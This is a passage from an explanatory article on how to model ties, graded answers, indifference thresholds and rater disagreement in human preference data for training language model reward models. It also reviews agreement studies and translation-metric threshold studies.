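The choice between the models matters even to developers who fit neither, because many of them throw away tied pairs and train on the rest. If Davidson's model is right, this doesn't distort the estimated gaps, because the remaining wins and losses still follow the Bradley-Terry odds. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, the gap estimated from the remaining labels is too large, and a pair with a true gap of 1.10 appears to have a gap of ln 5, or 1.61.

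Counting a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, errs in the other direction, underestimating the gap under both models. For the same pair, the Rao-Kupper shares become 70% to 30%, from which a Bradley-Terry fit estimates a gap of 0.85. Davidson's shares become 63% to 37%, which gives an estimate of 0.55, exactly half the true value.

### Graded answers

A scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" needs only more thresholds. The rater still perceives d + e, but now compares it with several cut points. With cut points c₁ < c₂ < … and the answers in order from "B is much better" up to "A is much better", the chance of the k-th answer or a lower one is

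P(answer ≤ k) = σ(c_k − d).

Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. The Rao-Kupper model is the special case with three answers and cut points at −α and +α.

Suppose that raters say "slightly better" when the perceived gap is between 1.10 and 2.20 and "much better" above 2.20. For a pair with a true gap of 1.10, the expected answers are:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A is much better | 25% |
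| A is slightly better | 25% |
| About equal | 40% |
| B is slightly better | 6% |
| B is much better | 4% |

Merging the two answers on each side gives the same 50%, 40% and 10% as before. The eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so it has one cut point at zero and three on each side. It yields no tie threshold, but the first cut points on either side of zero are similar, because they mark how large a gap must seem before the rater moves beyond the mildest answer.

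The cut points don't have to be symmetric. If raters tend to favor whichever text comes first, all the cut points shift the same way. Randomizing the order lets an analyst detect this shift and correct for it. Differences in how raters use words cause more difficulty. One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and using a single set of cut points for everyone makes that difference look like a difference in quality.

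### Fitting the cut points

The cut points come from maximum likelihood, just as the discrimination threshold did. For one pair with many answers, the Rao-Kupper fit needs no computer. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, setting the model's probabilities equal to them gives

d = ½ [logit(w) − logit(l)], α = −½ [logit(w) + logit(l)],

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Shares of 50% and 10% have logits of 0 and −2.20, so d and α both come out at 1.10.

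Davidson's model fits the same shares equally well with a gap of 1.61 and ν = 0.89. One pair can't show which model is right because each model has two parameters and the pair provides only two independent shares. Deciding between them requires pairs with different gaps but the same threshold.

The biographies with planted errors supply such pairs. Suppose that the hypothetical rater judges 200 of them again, this time with an "about equal" button:

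| Extra errors | Chose the cleaner text | About equal | Chose the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 34 | 5 | 1 |

As before, the gap is d = kx for x extra errors. The 200 answers are most probable under the Rao-Kupper formulas when k = 0.50 (standard error 0.06) and α = 0.79 (standard error 0.11).

Dividing by k converts both thresholds into errors. The tie threshold is 0.79/0.50, or about 1.6 errors. The discrimination threshold is 1.10/0.50, or 2.2 errors, which is close to the estimate from the forced choices. This rater stops saying "about equal" at gaps where they would still get a forced choice wrong more than a quarter of the time.

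The standard error of k is also slightly smaller than the 0.066 from 200 forced choices. A tie helps estimate k because it is evidence that the gap is small, but the gain in precision depends on the model being right.

An ordinary dataset has no planted errors, and each output needs its own score, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Software fits all the scores together with one shared set of cut points, or trains a reward model to produce the scores. A scale with more answer options has more cut points to estimate, and the estimate will be imprecise for any cut point that few answers cross.

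### An "about equal" button for robots

Robotics researchers used this model before it was common in work on language models. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot learns how its user would like it to move by showing the user two trajectories, asking which is better, and updating its estimate of the user's reward function. If the robot looks only for questions whose answers it can't predict, it may ask whether the user would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which the user can't answer reliably.

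Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, gives the highest possible score to a useless question, a comparison of two identical trajectories. Their alternative picks questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's uncertainty when giving it. This favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give easily.

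They also added an "about equal" button. The chance that a user presses it depends on a minimum perceivable difference δ, which comes from Krishnan's 1977 paper on thresholds of indifference. The chance of choosing A is σ(d − δ), where d is now the difference in reward, and the chance of a tie is (e^(2δ) − 1) times the product of the chances of choosing A and choosing B. This is the Rao-Kupper model rearranged, with δ in place of α.

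The researchers tested the button on simulated users with 100 random reward functions, in four tasks that included driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. They set δ to 1, at which a simulated user calls two equally good trajectories a tie 46% of the time. The button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, and the robot learned faster.

The button reduces wrong answers partly by turning some answers, both right and wrong, into ties. At a gap of 1.10 with δ at 1, it cuts wrong answers from 25% to 11% and right answers from 75% to 52%. A further simulation gives better evidence that the ties themselves were informative. Using the ties rather than ignoring them helped the robot in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the other.

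In another simulation, each user had a different δ, drawn between 0 and 2, and the robot had to learn it along with the reward function. The robot did best when it was given δ in advance, but even when it wasn't, it learned faster than from forced choices. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) later extended the range of answers to include scaled comparisons.

In all of these results on the button, the simulated users answered according to the formula that the robot assumed, so the results show only that the button helps if people behave like the model. When Bıyık and colleagues tested real people, 15 on the simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, they made them choose an option every time.

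### Seeing a difference and being willing to report one

Rao and Kupper described their parameter as a "threshold of sensory perception". But as with the lamps, a cautious rater will say "about equal" more often than a bold one who sees just as well. A team that tells raters to use the "about equal" button sparingly will also record fewer ties without improving anyone's judgment.

A second rater might detect errors exactly as well as the first (k = 0.50) but be twice as reluctant to commit (α of about 1.6), which raises the tie threshold to 3.2 errors. On biographies that differ by two errors, the first rater calls 30% of the pairs equal and the second calls 58% equal. If both had to choose, each would pick the cleaner text 73% of the time. An analyst who took the tie threshold as the edge of the indifference band would wrongly conclude that the second rater's band was twice as wide.

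The Rao-Kupper model can tell these two raters apart from their ties alone, because it estimates k and α separately. But it does so by assuming the shape of the curve, and the earlier shares of 50% wins, 40% ties and 10% losses show how much depends on that. Rao-Kupper puts the gap at 1.10 and Davidson puts it at 1.61. A forced choice on the same pairs would help to settle the matter, because the explanations of a tie make different predictions:

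| What a tie means | Better output chosen when forced, after a tie | Better output chosen when forced, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The rater saw nothing and can only guess | 50% | 70% |
| The perceived gap was below α (Rao-Kupper) | 62.5% | 75% |
| Ties split in the same odds as other answers (Davidson) | 83% | 83% |

In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater who declares a tie still has a faint impression that one output is better, and that impression is right more often than not. Benavoli and Azzimonti use one model, with the threshold δ, for people who may decline to choose. Their other model is for people who must choose between things they can barely distinguish, and it replaces δ with a spread that controls how often they choose wrongly.

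The most direct way to ask both questions is to have the rater pick an output and then say whether the two were about equal. The picks give the discrimination threshold, and the second answers show how large a gap the rater needs to report a difference. However, a rater who has just called a pair equal may look again before choosing. If so, the new judgment has a new error, and the Rao-Kupper prediction for the tied pairs rises from 62.5% towards 75%.

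An experimenter can avoid this by showing the tie button on a random half of the comparisons and analyzing how the answers differ between the two halves. The last column of the table then gives the predictions, but distinguishing 70% from 75% takes several hundred forced answers. Either design needs pairs in which one output is known to be better, such as those with planted errors.

Even with answers to both questions, we can't tell whether a rater who chooses at random sees no difference between the options or sees one and has no preference. Someone who likes the rhyming goldfish poem exactly as much as the looser one will split forced choices evenly, although the two poems look nothing alike. In their study with real people, Bıyık and colleagues asked after each forced choice whether the person could tell the difference between the options. A rater who answers yes but still chooses at random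 sees the difference and has no preference.

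## What agreement and rating studies show about language model outputs

Studies of language model outputs usually report either how far apart raters place two responses on a scale or how often two raters pick the same winner. Both numbers give some idea of how close the outputs are, but neither is an indifference threshold.

### Slider ratings followed by a choice

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared how people judge chatbot responses when reading them and when hearing a speech program read them aloud. The researchers took 100 prompts, each with two responses, from PRISM, a collection of live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A quarter of the prompts came from the tenth of conversations in which the two responses differed most in length. They left out offensive or distressing content.

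The study recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical response to a coherent one. Each participant judged pairs of responses to 20 prompts, either by reading or by listening, and each response received about nine ratings in each format. Participants read or heard the two responses one after the other and rated each on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) that did not display the number. They then chose one response or declared a tie.

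| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slider gap when the rater declared a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Mean slider gap when the rater chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median slider gap when the rater chose a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Reliability of a single rating | 0.241 | 0.312 |

The reliability is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from the responses. It is 0.241 here, which means that two people's ratings of the same written response correlate only weakly. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences in raters' generosity, which cancel out in a comparison because a generous rater scores both responses highly. On a subset of 30 prompts for which the study breaks the variation down, generosity accounted for only 24% of the variation. Another 67% came from neither the response nor the rater's general habits. Averages over several raters are more reliable.

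Raters also scored the response they saw second about 2.6 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the average gap in pairs judged a tie.

### Why a mean gap is not a threshold

Broukhim and colleagues call the mean gap on declared preferences a "decision threshold" and conclude that listeners have a narrower one than readers. But the mean gap also depends on which pairs the raters saw. Suppose each of two raters chooses a winner whenever he or she rates two responses more than 5 points apart. One sees pairs with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, and the other sees pairs with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 100. Their mean gaps on declared preferences will be 12.5 and 52.5, although both have a threshold of 5.

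In the study, the readers' mean gap was 41.4 points on one subset of 30 prompts and 31.9 on another, even though the two subsets had 15 prompts in common.

Readers and listeners judged the same pairs, so this can't explain the difference between them. If listeners needed a smaller difference before choosing, they should have declared fewer ties, but on the subset with reported tie rates, they declared ties about as often as readers (34% versus 36%). It seems more likely that listeners placed the responses closer together on the slider. The researchers consider a version of this explanation, that a flat synthetic voice makes responses seem more alike. A more expressive voice widened the listeners' gaps, though not by a statistically clear margin, and the gaps stayed narrow with two other voices.

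The tie threshold is the slider gap at which the share of ties falls to half. Finding it would require the share of ties at each gap size, but the published averages give a rough limit. The gap on ties averaged 3.3 points, so at most a third of ties can have had a gap of 10 points or more. If 36% of all answers were ties, then ties with gaps that large were at most 12% of all answers. At least half of the declared preferences, or 32% of all answers, also had a gap of 10 points or more. Ties therefore made up at most about a quarter of the answers in that range, and the tie threshold for text is probably below 10, far from the mean of 41.7.

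A rater's own slider scores are not enough to estimate the discrimination threshold, because the same rater sets both sliders and then picks a winner, so the scores and the choice will match even if the opinion is a whim. An analyst would have to measure the quality gap between the two responses independently, for example by averaging the other eight raters' scores, and plot how often the ninth rater chooses the response the others scored higher against that gap. Broukhim and colleagues published their data, so anyone could try this. The average of eight noisy ratings would still be an imprecise measure of quality, which would flatten the curve and make the threshold look too large.

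### How often two raters agree

The other common measure is the share of pairs on which two people pick the same winner. Broukhim and colleagues cite rates of 73% to 77% from *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used comparisons of summaries, and 63% from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's early chatbot data. Both figures are dated, since the models that wrote those texts were much weaker than today's.

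In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) sampled 720 pairs from the Anthropic data, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data, and had new raters judge them. The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science, and two students judged each pair. They had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined so that each student would interpret it in their own way.

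| Study | Material | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Hired labelers with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | Hired labelers with one another | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chatbot responses | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
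| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | Students with one another | 59% |

The rates differ partly because of differences in the texts, the people and the handling of ties. Anthropic's raters had no tie option, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could say that neither response was better, and did so 20% of the time. The 59% rate is based on counting two ties as agreement and a tie against a choice as disagreement. If a tie counts as agreeing with any answer, the rate is 81%.

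These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened. Both students declared a tie on about 9% of pairs, and only one did on 22%. They chose the same winner on 50% and opposite winners on 19%. Other ways of counting ties give other rates:

| Way of counting ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two ties agree, a tie and a choice disagree | 59% |
| A coin flip replaces every tie | about 65% |
| Only pairs on which both students chose a winner count | about 72% |
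| A tie agrees with any answer | 81% |

Breaking ties by coin flip comes closest to a forced choice, and the resulting agreement rate is near Anthropic's 63%. An agreement rate reported without its rule for ties can therefore mislead readers by about 20 points.

The students also rated each response separately from 1 to 5, at a different time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted those ratings into preferences, the preferences matched the same student's direct choice on 60% of pairs, barely above the agreement rate between two different students. Some of the mismatches are a tie in one format and a choice in the other, because a five-point scale produces many equal scores. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 88%.

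Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves, because the pairs that divided the students in one format mostly did not divide them in the other (the size of a pair's disagreement in the two formats correlated at only 0.2). But two raters per pair are too few to support this conclusion. Suppose half of the pairs were obvious and raters chose between the two responses at random, with equal probability, on the other half. Disagreement between two raters in one round would then correlate at only 0.33 with disagreement in another, even though the same pairs were ambiguous both times.

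### What an agreement rate reveals about margins

Suppose that a share 1/2 + δ of raters prefer output A to output B, where δ is the preference margin. Two raters whom an analyst picks independently will both choose A with probability (1/2 + δ)² and both choose B with probability (1/2 − δ)². These add up to 1/2 + 2δ², so over a whole dataset

agreement = 1/2 + 2E[δ²],

where E is the average over pairs. An agreement rate of 63% means that E[δ²] is 0.065. Its square root, the root-mean-square margin, is about 0.25.

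This limits how well any reward model can predict a single label. A perfect model would pick the response most raters prefer and match a new rater's label with probability 1/2 + |δ|. The average of |δ| can't exceed the root-mean-square margin, so the model's accuracy can't exceed 75.5%. Because |δ| can't exceed 1/2, it is at least 2δ², so the perfect model's accuracy is at least 63%.

When raters agree 63% of the time, a perfect model can score anywhere from 63% to 75.5%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. It scores 75.5% if raters split about 75 to 25 on every pair, and 63% if they are unanimous on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the remaining 74%.

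If all the raters share the same tastes, the first dataset has every pair at the edge of the indifference band and the second has three-quarters of its pairs in the middle of it. The agreement rate thus says almost nothing about how many pairs fall inside the band unless the analyst assumes something about how the quality gaps are distributed. A normal distribution centered on zero, together with the Bradley-Terry curve, gives the following estimates:

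| | 63% agreement | 72.6% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square margin | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Best possible accuracy, any distribution of gaps | 63% to 75.5% | 72.6% to 83.6% |
| Best possible accuracy, normal distribution | about 72% | about 80% |
| Pairs inside the band, any distribution of gaps | 0% to 99% | 0% to 73% |
| Pairs inside the band, normal distribution | about 58% | about 36% |

The estimates of 58% and 36% would be too high if some of the disagreement came from differences in taste, because raters who disagree about a pair may each find it easy to judge.

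The formula also assumes both raters come from the same pool, but Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. If the two groups have margins δ₁ and δ₂ on each pair, their agreement is 1/2 + 2E[δ₁δ₂]. In at least one of the groups, two raters must then agree with each other at least 63% of the time. If that group is the crowdworkers, their labels are more predictable than the table suggests.

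A reward model's measured accuracy can narrow the range of estimates for the best accuracy possible on a dataset. If a model matches 70% of fresh single labels in a dataset with 63% agreement, the dataset can't consist only of unanimous pairs and coin flips, because no model could do better than 63% on that mixture. The 70% score might still be close to the best possible or more than five points short of it. Either way, a developer would be badly wrong to assume that the missing 30% are the model's mistakes.

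### How large a difference people notice in translation

Translation researchers have plotted human judgments against a measured difference between texts, a relationship that agreement rates don't show. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how far one translation system must lead another on an automatic metric before people notice the difference. They used a proprietary dataset of 6,530 system pairs covering 94 languages.

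For each pair of systems, the study checked whether the metric and the human raters favored the same one. For each size of metric lead, it then took the 300 pairs with the closest leads and calculated how often the metric and the raters agreed. It fitted an S-shaped curve to these agreement rates. BLEU and ChrF, like chrF++, count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET-22 and CometKiwi are neural networks trained on human ratings.

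| Metric | Lead at which 75% of rankings match people's | Lead for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.79 | never reached |
| ChrF | 1.28 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi | 0.42 | 0.85 |

These numbers resemble discrimination thresholds, but they describe whole systems. An average over hundreds of sentences can reveal a difference that nobody would notice in a single sentence, so a lead of 1.28 ChrF points doesn't mean that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring system's translation of a given sentence three times in four.

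The metric can also be wrong. BLEU's agreement with human raters levels off below 90%, even at leads of six points, presumably because BLEU misses much of what raters value rather than because raters can't see the difference.

The fitted curve is φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂x)), where x is the lead, φ₁ is the ceiling and φ₂ sets the steepness. Kocmi and colleagues say they chose it for its visual fit. When two systems have equal scores, the formula gives half the ceiling. For BLEU, that is below 50%, and the curve doesn't reach 50% until the lead is 0.27 points. This mostly affects the estimates for small leads, and a psychometric function with its floor fixed at 50% would avoid it.

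A lead of two BLEU points matched people's ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. Most of this difference probably comes from BLEU, because CometKiwi did well on both kinds of pair with the same human judgments. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that unrelated systems are harder to compare because raters must weigh different styles and errors, which would fit the idea that dissimilar texts have a larger threshold.

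### Why the translation figures don't transfer easily

Machine translation researchers have rules of thumb about how many BLEU points matter. *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) compared such rules with statistically significant differences in human judgments. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the paper found that even a two-point BLEU difference doesn't reliably correspond to human judgments. Kocmi and colleagues' own curve gives 77.2% agreement with human judgments at a two-point difference.

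The newer thresholds also have limits. All ten metrics that Kocmi and colleagues tested agreed with human judgments less often on systems from 2022 and 2023 than on systems from 2019 to 2021. Agreement fell from 84.3% to 74.5% for CometKiwi and from 73.9% to 61.3% for BLEU. The newer systems may be closer in quality and so harder for people to rank, but the range of subjects and the rating procedure also changed. Almost none of these systems used a large language model, so the thresholds may not hold for the systems people use today.

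Kocmi and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether a one-point lead means the same at the bottom of a metric's range as at the top. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does. It reports that metrics are insensitive to small differences between translations of the same text, especially when the translations are good and similar to one another. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) therefore measures a metric's accuracy separately at different levels of translation quality.

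Literary translation provides a more serious counterexample. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations, but every automatic metric scored the machine translations higher. CometKiwi gave the machine translations 0.760 and the human ones 0.722. That is a lead of 3.8 points on the scale Kocmi and colleagues use, and in their data CometKiwi's ranking was nearly always right once the lead passed two points. A threshold from comparisons between machine translation systems can't be trusted for a comparison with a human translator.

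The small human check in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, which produced the Bengali result described earlier, does look at single sentences. It covered four languages, with one annotator comparing the old and new translations in each:

| Language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred the new translation | Preferred the old one | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
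| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

The paper reports a clear perceptibility threshold in these results but notes that the check is underpowered for the smaller gains. The evidence for a threshold is weak because each row has a different annotator, a different language and at most 50 sentences, so the effect of the gain's size is mixed with the effect of the annotator's habits. The Turkish annotator declared fewer ties than the Chinese one despite a gain less than a quarter as large, which suggests that the annotators differed in how readily they called two translations equal.

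### A partial curve for chat responses

None of these studies fits a psychometric function to individual raters' choices between chat responses. Broukhim and colleagues come fairly close in an analysis of how to spend less on raters. They had GPT-4o score every response ten times, sorted the 100 text prompts by the gap between the responses' average scores, and checked how often one person's ratings favored the same response as the full panel's ratings did.

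| Gap between GPT-4o's scores | One rater matched the panel |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 points | 49% |
| 3 to 5 | 56% |
| 5 to 11 | 59% |
| 11 to 23 | 64% |
| 23 to 74 | 78% |

The rise is consistent with a psychometric function. If we take the figures at face value, the curve crosses 75% at a gap of roughly 23 points or more. But each row contains only 20 prompts, and the top row covers 51 points of the scale.

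The agreement levels are also hard to interpret because each rater is compared with a panel that includes them. If nine raters' score differences were only normally distributed noise, each rater would still match the panel's winner about 61% of the time. But raters who gave both responses the same score may have lowered the figures. When GPT-4o gives two responses similar scores, they may be equally good, or GPT-4o may have missed a difference in quality.

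An experimenter could fix most of this by comparing each rater with a panel that excludes that rater and by using forced choice. Estimating one person's threshold would also require far more than 20 comparisons from that person, including catch trials.

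## Separating indifference from carelessness and from real disagreement

If 100 raters each compare the same two chatbot responses once and 50 choose A, all of them may be indifferent, or 50 may firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. As with the earlier 60–40 vote, the labels look the same in both cases, and adding more raters doesn't change that. Raters who click without reading also split evenly, as do raters who always choose the response on the left, if the order is random.

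### Asking the same rater again

Suppose each rater has their own probability p of choosing A, and m is the average of p over all the raters. Two different raters make the same choice with probability m² + (1 − m)². One rater who answers twice makes the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over the raters, the difference is

self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p from one rater to another. If everyone is indifferent, every p is 0.5, the variance is zero, and people agree with themselves as often as with each other, which is half the time. If half the raters firmly prefer each response, the variance is 0.25 and self-agreement rises to 100%, while agreement between raters stays at 50%. A milder split, in which half the raters choose A 75% of the time and half choose it 25% of the time, gives a self-agreement of 62.5%.

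Repeating items works only if raters judge them afresh the second time. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat it and look more decided than they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't record real preferences. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

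Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a study close to this test, in which students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. This could mean that the students had few stable tastes of their own, but the change from separate ratings to direct comparisons may have caused many of the mismatches.

Repeating a pair can't distinguish an indifferent rater from a careless one, because both answer at random. It can also mistake a habit for a preference, since a rater who always clicks on the left will give the same answer every time. Swapping the order of the responses exposes the habit, and pairs with an obvious winner expose the carelessness. Here are the results to expect from each kind of rater:

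| Cause of the even split | Same choice on repeat | Same choice with the order swapped | Correct on an obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Everyone clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone clicks on the left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |

Real groups of raters show a mixture of indifference, carelessness and real disagreement, and a few attention checks won't find everyone who is careless. A rater who answers at random a fifth of the time gets only a tenth of the obvious pairs wrong on average, and has a 35% chance of getting all ten right on a ten-pair check.

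### Ties, strength of preference and response time

A tie button helps separate indifference from real disagreement, because indifferent raters can press it and raters with firm preferences have no reason to. As described earlier, however, cautious raters press it more often than bold ones who see the same difference. Asking how much better the chosen response is gives similar evidence. Votes of "slightly better" on both sides suggest that the responses are close, while votes of "much better" on both sides suggest that people want different things. Neither method identifies careless raters, because they may press any button.

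Response time can help without any extra questions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, assume that people take longer to choose between options of similar value. In one version of their model, response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of

e^−(c₁δ + c₂),

where δ is the absolute difference in value on a scale from 0 to 1, c₁ is how strongly the person's speed depends on that difference, and c₂ is how fast the person is in general. If c₁ is 2, choosing between two equally good options takes 2.7 times as long, on average, as choosing between options that differ by half the scale.

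Jiang and colleagues tested the approach on 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts, whose eye movements they also tracked. They report that people's preferences were fitted better when the models used response times and gaze as well as choices. This may not hold for chatbot responses. The recorded time includes reading, and two pages of text take longer to read than a table of contract terms, whatever the reader thinks of them. An analyst would have to correct for length. Even then, a quick answer could come from a rater with a firm preference or from one who didn't read the responses.

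### How reliability models treat a consistent minority

Most datasets contain no repeats, but each rater judges many pairs, so an analyst can check how often a rater agrees with everyone else. The standard way to do this comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has one correct answer. In the simplest version for two options, each rater finds that answer with a fixed probability q, the rater's accuracy. The analyst knows neither the answers nor the accuracies and estimates them in turn:

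1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as the first guess at the correct answer.
2. Estimate each rater's q as the share of pairs on which the rater chose that answer.
3. Work out the answers again by a weighted vote, in which each rater's vote counts for ln(q/(1 − q)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The full algorithm follows the same logic but keeps a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. A rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, and 0 at 50%.

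Suppose five attentive raters judge 100 pairs of responses. In 60 pairs, one response contains an obvious mistake and all five raters choose the other. In the remaining 40, both responses are accurate but one is longer. Three raters always prefer the shorter one and two always prefer the longer one.

The calculation starts from the majority's choices, so the three raters who like short responses get an accuracy of 100% (set to 99% in this example to keep the weights finite), and the two who like long responses get 60%. On the pairs that differ in length, the weighted vote turns a split of three to two into odds of more than 400,000 to one that the shorter response is correct, and another round doesn't change the result.

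A rater who clicked at random on 80% of the pairs would also get an accuracy of 60%. The two raters in the minority would repeat all their choices a week later, whereas the careless rater would repeat only 52%. The model gives all three the same score because it measures agreement with the other raters and cannot represent two tastes.

If the analyst starts the algorithm from the minority's choices instead, it converges on those choices and estimates the three majority raters' accuracy at 60%. The majority's solution has a higher likelihood only because it treats two raters as unreliable rather than three.

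Crowd-BT, a later model for pairwise comparisons, has the same problem. It gives each rater a number η between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(rater chooses A) = η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(−d),

where d is a quality gap that all raters share. A rater with η = 1 follows the shared scale, one with η = 0.5 clicks at random, and one with η = 0 reverses it. If all 100 pairs had differed only in length, the two raters in the minority would have ended up with η near zero. The model would then count their votes for long responses as evidence in favor of short ones.

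These models are useful for questions with one right answer, such as which biography contains a planted error. When people's tastes differ, a low score may mean only that the rater is in the minority.

### Why people split over chatbot responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators' votes split in two datasets of chatbot responses, most of them to real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the response they chose was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

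They called a pair diverging if raters chose different winners, unless every rater had either declared a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes, and three of them then labeled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

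| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
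| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table is good evidence of how the responses differed, but weaker evidence of what the raters were thinking. If two responses were equally good and one was twice as long, the researchers would probably have listed length as the cause, even if the raters had chosen at random. Their list has no entry for pairs that raters found about equally good or for careless clicks, because reading the responses can't reveal either.

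The strength ratings help separate indifference from real disagreement. In the test data, one rater called A significantly better and another said the same of B in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (about 15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (about 12%). Shared indifference is an unlikely explanation for these pairs, though careless raters may account for some of them. The percentages from this stricter test are therefore a safer estimate of real disagreement than 24% or 39%.

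The researchers then trained reward models from Llama 3, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's label. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the reward model gave to its own favorite:

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
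|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when people split as when they agreed. Their confidence on split pairs was 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, outside the indifference band. Training on all the labels lowered confidence to 66% on split pairs and 67% on agreed ones, so it didn't separate the two. For a split pair, 66% may be about right, because a three-to-one vote would justify 75% and a two-to-two vote 50%. In that case the error is in the agreed pairs' 67%, which is far too low.

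The reward models gave lower probabilities when most raters declared a tie. They had apparently learned something about which pairs people find equal but very little about which pairs people disagree on. One likely reason is that tied responses tend to resemble each other, while split pairs differ in length or format, and a reward model that has learned that raters prefer longer responses on average will score the two responses in such pairs far apart.

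Raters may also disagree in forced choices because several responses are good enough. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent can reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to local questions, instead of picking the best. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three people.

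That figure doesn't show that the accepted responses represent distinct points of view, because the participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. The figure does show that people accept most responses when they are allowed to. A forced choice can conceal much of this acceptance, since a person who accepts both responses still has to reject one.

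### When the same person gives different answers

Ghafouri and colleagues are skeptical for another reason. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and that these answers change almost at random when the survey is repeated. The researchers call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so they change with the wording or the occasion.

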